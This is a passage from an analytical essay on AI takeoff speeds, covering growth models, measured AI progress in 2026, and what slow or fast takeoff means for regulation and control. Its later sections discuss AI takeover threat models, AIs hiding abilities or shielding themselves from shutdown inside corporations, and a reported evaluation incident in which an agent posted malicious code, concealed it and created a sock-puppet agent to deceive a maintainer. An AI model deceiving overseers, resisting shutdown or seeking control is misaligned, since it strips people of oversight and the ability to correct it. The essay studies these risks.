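where G is the yearly growth of total consumption and v is the share of capital that people use to make more capital. The rate at which they discount the future is d, about 3% a year, and n is population growth, which was 1.4% in 1995. The last quantity, i, is the fraction of an investment's benefits that goes to the investor. Hanson set it at a half, "somewhat arbitrarily". He estimated v at 34% for 1995, which gives growth of 3.4% a year.

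As v approaches i, the denominator approaches zero and growth rises sharply, reaching 14% a year when v is 45% and 78% when v is 49%. But people will invest that much only if there are enough projects with high returns. In the model, the least profitable project funded would need to return 32% a year when v is 45% and 160% when v is 49%, compared with 10% in 1995.

This is why Hanson thought that explosive growth needed an argument of its own. To cause it, a technology has to improve nearly every kind of investment. If it only makes some projects hugely profitable, investors use up the extra profit racing to be first. Bottlenecks make such broad improvement difficult. If electricity suddenly cost almost nothing to generate, for example, the economy would gain little at first, because most of what customers pay is for transporting it. Hanson also listed land, raw materials, skilled workers,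 courts and regulatory approval as possible bottlenecks.

Hanson did not rule out explosive growth. By his estimates, v had risen from about a third of i in 1825 to about two thirds in 1995. If the trend continued in a straight line, v would come close to i around 2150, and the economy would switch to the fast mode through the combined effect of many technologies. This extrapolation is the weakest part of the paper. Bostrom pointed out that it rested on three data points and a fourth that Hanson called very crude. Hanson agreed this was a problem and said he didn't expect better data to fit a straight line.

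Bostrom also thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology together would be useful enough across the economy to meet Hanson's conditions. AI that could do any mental work would at least remove the shortage of skilled workers, which electricity and ordinary computers can't do. It wouldn't remove limits such as the supply of land or the need for building permits. Hanson accepted that both technologies might be very widely useful, but doubted that early breakthroughs would lead quickly to more advanced ones.

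Transformative change doesn't require the fast mode. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who observed that ordinary growth of 3.5% a year would make the world economy about thirty times larger in a century. Morris argued that the world doesn't have the resources to produce thirty times as much of what it produces now, so the economy would have to change in kind. AI that only doubled the growth rate to 7% a year, and kept it there, could therefore bring about such a change in about fifty years.

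### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Twenty years after Hanson's paper, Christiano proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

That is extremely fast by today's standards. World output now doubles every 20 to 30 years, according to a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. A 25-year doubling means growth of 2.8% a year, while a four-year doubling means 19%. If growth of 19% lasted for 25 years, the economy would become 76 times larger instead of twice as large. Davidson called anything above 30% a year "explosive growth", and that threshold isn't much higher than the growth rate in the slow phase of Christiano's slow takeoff.

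Christiano expected the slower doubling to come first, and that has mostly been the pattern in history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked estimates of world output going back thousands of years for times when output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The industrial revolution was not one of them. But estimates for such early dates are sparse, and the later doublings all happened in an economy run by humans.

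*A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that even steady progress in AI could fail the test. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to the human level. With a little human growth, though, total output more than doubles over those four years, so the takeoff in this example counts as slow.

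Now suppose that AI output grows tenfold every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times it. In the four years before that, AI adds only about 12% to the economy, and ordinary human growth adds about the same. The economy doesn't double over those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew at the same rate every year.

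The test also leaves out some large changes. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that world output might never double in one year, and calls this "no takeoff". If superhuman machines made output double every eight years for thirty years, the economy would become more than thirteen times larger, but this would be neither a slow nor a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. That growth would probably be enough for the lower-bound argument.

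### Output that stays on trend

Yudkowsky objected that world output might not grow unusually fast until it was too late to matter. In the 2021 debate, he wrote that, most likely, "growth stays at 5%/year" until an AI suddenly kills everyone. There would then be no four-year doubling, and people would not see the economy speed up beforehand.

Yudkowsky's reasoning is surprisingly similar to Kelly's, since much of it concerns bottlenecks. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time was spent getting it approved and into use. If those stages take 300 days, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour saves less than one day in 301. He also observed that governments could already raise output enormously by opening borders and allowing more housing, but don't. He expected that they would also block AIs that build houses.

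Kelly concluded from the bottlenecks that people could relax. Yudkowsky concluded that weaker AIs would have little effect on the economy, and that the first AI to have a large effect would be powerful enough to ignore regulators. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that an AI with hostile plans might hide some of its abilities, which would also keep economic output low until it was ready to act.

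A change could fail to show up in official figures even without regulation or deceit. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI makes almost free, and half on things whose prices stay the same. Their old basket of goods now costs about half as much, so output measured by that basket roughly doubles and then stops rising. Amdahl's law applies again here, with b at 50%, so it makes little difference whether the first group of prices falls a hundredfold or a millionfold.

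Christiano answered that his claim about progress already included all the real bottlenecks. He meant that if AI doubled the speed of AI research, the whole field would achieve twice as much, whatever the delays. He admitted that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept this from ever happening. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. A bottleneck can therefore make a takeoff more sudden by holding back change that later comes all at once.

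Yudkowsky's claim that weaker AIs would change little is the part of his objection that matters for the lower-bound argument. If he is right, machines somewhat more intelligent than people might leave the economy much as it was, and a modest lower bound on intelligence would not be enough for transformative change. But he assumed that AI would go from useful to unstoppable in less time than it takes to get new products approved. In a soft takeoff lasting thirty years, regulators would have time to approve many products and researchers could complete three ten-year trials one after another, so delays of a few years would matter much less. Outright bans could matter as much as ever, since restrictions on housing and migration have lasted for decades despite their cost.

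## Whether measured AI progress sets a minimum rate

Delays of a few years matter less in a long takeoff, but the case for one still needs evidence that intelligence will keep rising for that long. The arguments from brains, copies and circuits can't provide it because they contain no dates. Futurists have therefore often turned to records of past progress, which do have dates, first for computer chips and lately for AI.

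### Moore's law as an argument

Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil based their predicted dates on the steady growth of computing power. In 1998 Yudkowsky dismissed Moore's law as an argument, which fits his reply to Hanson that past growth is no guide to a mind that redesigns itself. If he was right, extrapolating from past growth would give a rate far too low for such a mind, but that rate could still serve as a lower bound.

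The novelist William Hertling used Moore's law to argue for a Singularity without a hard takeoff. He was answering Ramez Naam, a technologist and fellow novelist, who thought the Singularity was further away than it appeared. Hertling agreed with Naam that no AI would leap far past humanity within days or weeks. If the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers, it will be too big for anyone to run many copies side by side. If it has 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each takes ten hours of training and two of testing, trying them all will take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years.

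After that, Hertling's argument relied on better hardware. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI needs about 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Alternatively, one AI could run up to 10,000 times faster. Within twenty years, one AI would become a population of AIs that think faster than people and have different motives. Hertling expected the future to be unknowable and probably out of human control, which he called "very much a singularity".

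Hertling's argument comes closer than anything on the mailing lists to the whole argument from lower bounds. It starts from a level (one human-level AI), adds a rate (Moore's law), and concludes that the world will be transformed. Hertling says he doesn't expect a hard takeoff, and his argument doesn't require the AI to be good at redesigning itself.

Hertling's reason for doubting a hard takeoff weakens over time, though. Once computers are 10,000 times faster, the 12,000 hours of training and testing shrink to 72 minutes. An AI that had stayed the same size and still had 1,000 good ideas left could finish a round of improvements in that time. This is the hardware overhang that Sandberg and Shulman worried about. Faster improvement doesn't undermine Hertling's conclusion, which only requires growth to be at least as fast as he assumed. The twenty-year period is a bigger problem, because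 it begins only when somebody builds the first human-level AI, and Moore's law then has to last until it ends.

### Why such curves flatten

Thorstad objects that computers have gained far less in capability than in transistors. This applies only partly to Hertling, who starts with a human-level mind and mostly multiplies it. Another of Thorstad's objections is more damaging. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites an economic study of Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept chips improving on schedule only by putting far more money and people into research. An eighteenfold rise in effort over 43 years is about 7% a year. The steady improvement in chips doesn't show the growing effort needed to sustain it.

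Thorstad's explanation is Hanson's first lesson from history, that people use up the easy improvements first. This has also happened in drug research, where US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face this problem too, because it comes from the subject and not from whoever is studying it.

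He also mentions a well-known model from 1960 in which world population becomes infinite in 2026. A much more cautious forecast from the same data would also have been wrong. World population was about three billion in 1960 and grew by roughly 2% a year in that decade. Someone who took 2% as a safe minimum would have expected about 11 billion people by now, but there are a little over eight billion. The growth rate fell because families chose to have fewer children, which no one could have predicted from the population curve.

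In much of his paper, Thorstad argues against faster growth than the lower-bound argument needs. He treats even a doubling every two years as often too slow for an intelligence explosion, though that rate would be more than enough for a soft takeoff. He also sets aside some weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, objected that every curve that looks exponential turns into an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. Computing depends on how many particles we can reach, and since nothing travels faster than light, that number can grow at most with the cube of time. A quantity growing that way grows by about 3% in its hundredth year and 0.3% in its thousandth, so no fixed percentage can be a minimum growth rate forever. But the argument needs a minimum for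 only a few decades, and the physical limit Szabo describes doesn't show that growth will flatten that soon.

Szabo also objected that the growth had been in particular operations, such as arithmetic, logic and typesetting, and never in intelligence as a whole. A machine can do quadrillions of sums for every one a person does and still be able only to add. This objection fairly described computers when he wrote it. It fits today's models less well, since one system can write software, answer physics questions and play chess, but it is still a good reason to ask what a rising line on a graph measures.

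### Chips, money and prices

The research group Epoch AI tracks the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. In October 2026 it estimated that this total had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips, the total grew roughly sixfold. Epoch found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips.

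These figures are for new chips. If sales levelled off, the world's total stock would still grow until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived. But its percentage growth rate would fall each year, and the comparison argument depends on that rate.

The capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, has grown faster than raw computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, this capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power rose 2.6-fold. The November 2026 estimate accounts for memory and how quickly chips pass data to one another.

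Spending has grown even faster than the supply of chips. The same list puts spending on computing and infrastructure by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, and that of its rival OpenAI threefold. At fourfold a year, Anthropic alone would spend about $2.6 trillion a year by 2029, and by 2031 more than the whole US economy now produces. This trend therefore has to slow within a few years, whatever happens to AI.

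*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks, over three years, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

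An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed this to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. The rate depends on the task and on how long ago AI first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell seven- to tenfold a year for game-like puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. When AI has just reached a score, the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls at 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

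One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies lose money, so investors are paying for part of the fall in price. They are, but selling a service at half its cost would explain only a factor of two, and the science exam became 725 times cheaper. Another reader raised a stronger objection, that open-ended work also requires retries and someone to check the result, and those costs may be falling much more slowly.

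Hertling allowed ten years for the cost of running an AI to fall 100-fold and twenty years for it to fall 10,000-fold. At the 13-fold annual rate, the first drop would take less than two years and the second less than four. At the slower 4.7-fold rate, a 10,000-fold drop would take about six years. Nobody can yet apply these rates to an AI that matches people at everything, because no such AI exists. Lower running costs, like extra copies, also increase the amount of thinking without improving its quality.

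### Rising scores

Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single capabilities index. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability have improved by 6 points a year.

We can't convert 14 points a year into a percentage growth rate, because the index has no natural zero. The rise is linear on this scale but could be exponential on another, as with chess ratings. Thorstad would point out that the inputs grew exponentially over the same period while the score rose linearly, the pattern he found in chess and Go. A critic of his could reply that each point may represent a larger improvement than the last.

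So three sensible measures of the same two years give a 13-fold yearly improvement, a 2.5-fold yearly improvement, and a 14-point gain. All three show rapid progress, but none is the agreed scale that Hanson asked for and that the comparison argument requires.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI now does part of the work of improving AI, it might keep up the rate of progress when other causes weaken. The simplest way to find out how much it helps is to ask the researchers, but their answers aren't very reliable. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's use of such a staff survey in May (METR 2026). It considered the results weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed, and partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

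METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying Anthropic from the inside, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's staff examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. They tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

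The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and is 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would support a single jump, with progress otherwise at the same rate as before; the acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are added.

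A hard takeoff depends on whether AI's help compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. A lower bound requires only that progress hasn't slowed, and even the lowest estimate, 1.1, is above 1. People who disagree about compounding can therefore accept the same minimum, at least for one company over one year.

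Naam, whom Hertling had been answering, is still a sceptic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If a loop with a fifth of the strength it needs means that each gain makes possible another a fifth as large, all the later gains add up to only a quarter of the first, which is the outcome Yudkowsky calls a "fizzle".

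Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but he was writing six weeks before METR published its study. METR's evidence on this point is better because it includes models he could not have known about. His estimate of the loop could still be right. AI might double the pace of research while most improvements to AI still come from people and new chips. In that case, AI's help would stop growing without them. How far self-improvement would go on its own is still largely guesswork. Cotra calls her extrapolation naive, and Naam says he could be wrong. Noah Smith, the economist whose blog published Naam's essay, wrote in his introduction that the case "necessarily rests on a lot of assumptions".

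Smith then came very close to the lower-bound argument. He doubted that the dispute mattered much in practice, because AI was improving so quickly anyway. "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike", he wrote, whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. Naam, a leading critic of the intelligence explosion, also expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. So he still predicts something like a soft takeoff, or at least the rapid growth that a soft takeoff would need.

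*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) also provides direct evidence about which parts of research AI can do. It describes a test in which AI agents try to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gave. One invention is a small sample, but the result would make sense if AI mostly speeds up the programming and experiments while people supply the new ideas. In that case, the pace of research still depends on how quickly people have new ideas.

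Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from 20 November, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A test can't show further progress once models get nearly everything right, so the measured rate may drop even when the true rate doesn't.

### Famous proofs and ordinary growth

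In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization.

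Also in November, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that American businesses produced 2.1% more per hour of work than a year before. That growth rate, near the bottom of its range for the past two years, would double output per hour in 33 years.

The comparison is imperfect because the productivity figure covers the summer and the proofs came later. Official statistics also miss some of what AI adds. Epoch AI estimated in August that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out part of the value created by companies, chiefly Nvidia, that design chips but have others make them. Adding the full 0.3 points to productivity growth brings it to 2.4%, which is still far from explosive.

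Mathematics is an unusually easy field for AI to transform, because it involves almost no waiting and a program can check a formal proof at once. Most paid work lacks these advantages. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the models' work by the standards they apply to people. The two best models scored 65% on average. Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models and reported that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

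Hong and her colleagues give several reasons why test scores have risen faster than economic impact. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do instead of what people can do. Companies also sometimes train their models for the tests. A model can therefore prove theorems that no human could and still be a poor replacement for an office worker.

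AI can evidently be superhuman in some fields while the economy grows at an ordinary rate. This is a problem for careless versions of the argument's second step, in which any intelligence beyond the human level is enough for transformative change. It isn't a counterexample to the careful version, because a system that does much of its work worse than an ordinary employee is not yet more intelligent than people in general. We also can't infer from the growth figures what a system more intelligent than people in general would do to the economy, or how much of the effect of present AI is still to come as businesses learn to use it.

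### What would have to continue

AI's existing abilities set a secure lower bound on the level of intelligence machines can reach. If Lean has checked a proof that an AI found, then machines can find proofs at least that hard, even if later progress disappoints. The low prices are equally secure, since someone has already sold answers at four hundredths of a cent. Human brains show only that matter can think as well as we do. The bound from AI is stronger, because in mathematics machines have now gone further than any person had. But it covers only abilities that AI has shown, which don't yet include general superhuman intelligence.

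A lower bound on rate is different, because it is a claim about years that haven't happened. Progress at a given speed until now means progress at that speed in future only if whatever caused it continues, or something else takes its place. The causes that appear in the measurements are these:

| Cause | Latest measurement | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | New computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year | Shortages of money, factories or electricity |
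| More spending | Fourfold a year at Anthropic, threefold at OpenAI | Investors or customers stop paying |
| Better chips for running agents | Capacity up 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing power | Designers use up the easy gains |
| Better algorithms | Part of the 13-fold yearly fall in prices | Good ideas become harder to find |
| AI's help with research | Perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic | AI remains poor at inventing new methods |

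The factors in the table depend on each other. Spending pays for the chips, and the chips run both the experiments and the AI that helps with them, so a loss of funding would weaken nearly every factor at once. Epoch AI examined Anthropic's finances in August and thought money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. This assessment is a better guide to the next year or two than to the next twenty.

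On the other hand, the causes don't have to last forever or keep their present strength for the trend to set a minimum. Suppose the yearly fall in prices fades so quickly that each year's factor is only the square root of the one before. Prices would fall 13-fold in the first year, 3.6-fold in the second, 1.9-fold in the third, and soon hardly at all, but the total fall would still approach 169-fold. A forecaster who assumes that progress will fade no faster than this can get a modest minimum from the trend, though only for the price of thought and not its quality.

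An argument that depends on decades of growth requires more assumptions. Moore's law lasted for decades only because the industry kept increasing its effort, and AI companies can't keep quadrupling their spending for nearly that long. Once spending stops growing that fast, a minimum rate would depend mainly on better algorithms and on AI's own contribution to research, the causes researchers have measured least well.

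People could also decide to stop AI development. Mowshowitz, who thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away and expects it to go very badly, notes that governments could halt the companies or the companies could halt themselves. Such a decision could end the trend at any time, and no one could predict it from the past figures.

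## What a slow takeoff changes for safety and control

Governments and companies would need time to make a decision like that, and more time to enforce it. A hard takeoff might be over before they could do either. Many futurists expected a Singularity whether the takeoff was fast or slow, but they cared about the speed because they thought it determined whether people could still influence the outcome.

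### Hibbard's case for regulation

SL4 members argued about this in May 2003. Yudkowsky's institute, SIAI, had published guidelines for "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose aims are good for humanity. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the guidelines ignored politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that wealthy organisations would build the most powerful AIs to serve their own aims, which would be profit for companies and political and military power for governments. He thought only regulation, backed by a strong public movement, could protect everyone else.

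In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied that this advice assumed a very different kind of AI from the one he expected. He listed six of Hibbard's assumptions and rejected them all. One was that there would be no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, because everyone's systems would improve at about the same rate. Another was that government inspectors could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Yudkowsky wrote that programs that had large social effects but couldn't improve themselves rapidly were "not the kind of AI I worry about".

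Two weeks later, Goertzel traced the dispute to the speed of takeoff. He wrote that a soft takeoff allows "many obvious possibilities for safeguarding", such as regulation and careful peer review, but a hard takeoff does not. He thought Hibbard was exploring those possibilities, while much of what the institute said applied better to a hard takeoff. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he didn't find very reassuring.

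Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quoted Goertzel's message and accepted that timing mattered. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and thought that years or decades more would pass before the "true singularity", when intelligence would rise very quickly to very high levels. His soft takeoff therefore ends in a fast rise after a long warning. He expected this second delay because difficult technical problems would remain and because a mind needs experience to use its intelligence well, which takes people decades. The latter reason is weak, because only the first machine of its kind would have to mature slowly before its makers could copy it.

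Hibbard wrote that if events moved too fast for governments to respond, nobody needed to worry about regulation because it would come too late. If governments had time, he was sure they would regulate AI, since voters would not accept unregulated AI any more than unregulated nuclear power.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would make a safe Singularity more likely. Hibbard proposed that any machine that can learn and can perform more than a set number of operations a second must start with human happiness as its only aim. It would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. He guessed a limit of 10^15 operations a second, which lies between Bostrom's low and high estimates for a human brain. Because chips are everywhere but only a few factories make them, he suggested enforcing the rule with chips that stop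 working in large clusters unless they have an inspection certificate.

This plan depends on a soft takeoff, in which large projects remain visible for years. But regulators would have to keep revising its limit for as long as the takeoff lasted. A single modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so the limit Hibbard chose in 2003 would now apply to ordinary servers.

Yudkowsky also doubted that governments would use the time a slow takeoff gave them well. He wrote that Congress is dangerous because it can't understand "how little it knows". Hibbard saw this as contempt for democracy. They would still have disagreed about government even if they had agreed on the speed of takeoff.

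### What Vinge and Moravec wrote

LessWrong's *AI takeoff* credits Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil with the view that a soft takeoff would be both safer and easier to engineer. Vinge did say in 1998 that it would be safer, and he gave his reasons in his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. Under "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing", he described a transition that might take less than 100 hours and begin with no more warning than an avalanche. It could be a side effect of an innocent experiment, an accidental result of a marketing campaign, or the climax of an arms race. People might have no chance to plan for it. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff.

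Vinge thought bans on research would probably be futile, so he proposed trying for a soft takeoff by amplifying human intelligence. He admitted that this might not slow the transition, but it could help researchers keep up with events and give large numbers of people a chance to think about them. So he wanted a soft takeoff partly to narrow the gap between people and machines, which extra years alone wouldn't guarantee.

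Vinge's friend Mike Gannis pointed out a danger in enhancing people. Evolution left humans with violent instincts, and machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive than enhanced people. Vinge accepted the objection and proposed encouraging public research, so that not all the work would be secret and military, and spreading the benefits as widely as possible.

Moravec's account of a gradual path supports calling it "easier" more than "safer". In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) expected robots to advance in small steps, from the mental level of a lizard to those of a mouse, a monkey and a human, a path that "demands no great theories or insights". But he also thought the robots could displace people from existence "rather quickly", which alarmed him less than it did many others because he regarded the robots as humanity's children. With advance planning, he thought,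 people might create "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, but the future would belong to the "wild" ones, an outcome few people who want a safe takeoff have in mind.

Moravec gave a good example of how slow development can make machines more reliable. Factory owners sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, ran over someone's foot or fell down the stairs. Engineers fixed the most common failures, which exposed rarer ones, and then fixed those. Some robots eventually worked for years without a fault, though only on fixed routes. This method works when someone notices each failure and it does little enough damage that the engineers can try again.

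### How much depends on design

People could aim for a soft takeoff only if they had some control over its speed. In November 2010, Anissimov listed reasons on the Extropians' successor list to expect a fast rise once an artificial mind reached human level. He complained that most transhumanists dismissed the idea without addressing such points. Atkins addressed them one by one and argued that nearly all of them depended on how designers built the mind:

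| Advantage Anissimov claimed | Atkins's reply |
|---|---|
| It could stay awake all the time | That depends on how it stores and organises memories, and is less certain for a mind based on the brain |
| It could give extra computing power to whichever part needed it | A highly integrated mind may not have parts that it can speed up separately |
| It could absorb more hardware | Other computers may work very differently, and it would need permission or have to take them over |
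| It could copy itself to get more done | People leave many mutually beneficial opportunities unused, so an AI might too |
| It could have a built-in sense for code | General intelligence doesn't make a mind an expert in what it is made of, as humans show |

Atkins also noted that learning in a brain-like mind would be spread across its connections, so its owners could copy the whole mind but couldn't easily move one skill into a different mind. She mostly conceded that an AI could make far better use of information on the internet than people do.

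Anissimov was largely right about the systems people went on to build. Today's AI models run in many copies at once, don't sleep and are very good at writing code. But Atkins's general point still holds, because people have some control over the speed of a takeoff. Companies decide how many copies to run, how much hardware to buy and which skills to train. Competition discourages them from using that control to slow down, since a company that builds a slower system may lose to a rival with a faster one.

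### One leader or many

A slow takeoff might also prevent any one group from dominating. If AI improves gradually in many places, the leader's rivals are never far behind and can join forces against it. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He adopted Christiano's picture of a future like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world at 30% or more.

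He argued from military history that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past three centuries. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead gives the same advantage, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months is enough.

The leader wouldn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything others published and keep its own discoveries secret. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project that built the first American atomic bomb, but still needed four more years to make its own. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep secrets for long enough, since investors often fund such companies for years without a profit.

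He later withdrew the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world), explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is three years ahead, and then the whole field speeds up tenfold. Its rivals can now make the same progress in under four months. By his reckoning, a takeover at the new pace would require a three-year lead, which is thirty years' worth of ideas at the old pace. A project that makes only a small part of the world's discoveries is unlikely to build up that much.

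Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible if progress was concentrated enough. He thought a company that did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead, but not a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight a war against the US government, because it might gain control of it through lobbying and activism, using advanced technology. He usually imagined that AIs the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company.

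Charlie Stross, a science fiction writer, had suggested something similar in 2001, when Jones asked the Extropians list how the Singularity might take off. Stross replied that they should also consider limited companies. A company can own property, follow the rules in its charter and give orders to other companies it owns. Stross knew of companies that owned each other in a circle. He wondered whether a company's constitution could require it to carry out instructions written as computer code, and whether people might put the first conscious AIs inside companies to protect them from being switched off. Such an AI could acquire property and legal power through ordinary business, without needing a sudden leap in intelligence, and a slow takeoff would give it more time to do so.

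Several rivals can restrain one another, but each may also take risks to keep up. If they all use AI with similar flaws, having many systems may not help. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo described a disaster in which powerful AIs form a coalition and overthrow human control, although none of them could do it alone.

Even supporters of a slow takeoff may not expect the decades Hibbard hoped for. In the slow view that Cotra (2026) describes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science. In the fast version, a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons. She would prefer a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before dealing with that of 2200. That extra time is useful but leaves little room to write laws and set up inspections.

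### Aims that time does not fix

A slower takeoff gives people more warning and more chances to learn from mistakes, but it doesn't by itself give an AI good aims. Yudkowsky made this objection to Hibbard's proposed regulation, arguing in a message Hibbard quoted that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness might drug people or replace them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The rule would "appear to work" as long as the AI couldn't replace people or calculated that it would lose if it tried, so years of testing might find nothing wrong.

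By contrast, the mistakes of Moravec's factory robots were visible, and their makers could correct them. Yudkowsky's argument applies only to AIs that are intelligent enough to wait for the right moment or still too weak to do any harm. Many flawed systems misbehave early. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) gives an example that Christiano described at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. During a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub. It then tried to hide what it had done, and created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable. People discovered this and could learn from it, but they might have missed it if the agent had been better at deception.

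AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the central difficulty was that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different. Paul Christiano helped invent the usual method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Both warned that this method rewards high ratings, which an AI may get without helping anyone. That would be a problem at any speed of takeoff, but a slow one would give researchers more time to look for a better method.

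Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, separated speed from aims when he summarized the institute's argument. The first step was that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff. The second was that the resulting superhuman AI would probably be too far out of harmony with human values to keep people around. Goertzel thought the argument made sense but rejected its premises. Someone who rejects only the first step still has to deal with an AI with bad aims, though it may take decades to become dangerous.

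### Christiano's warning

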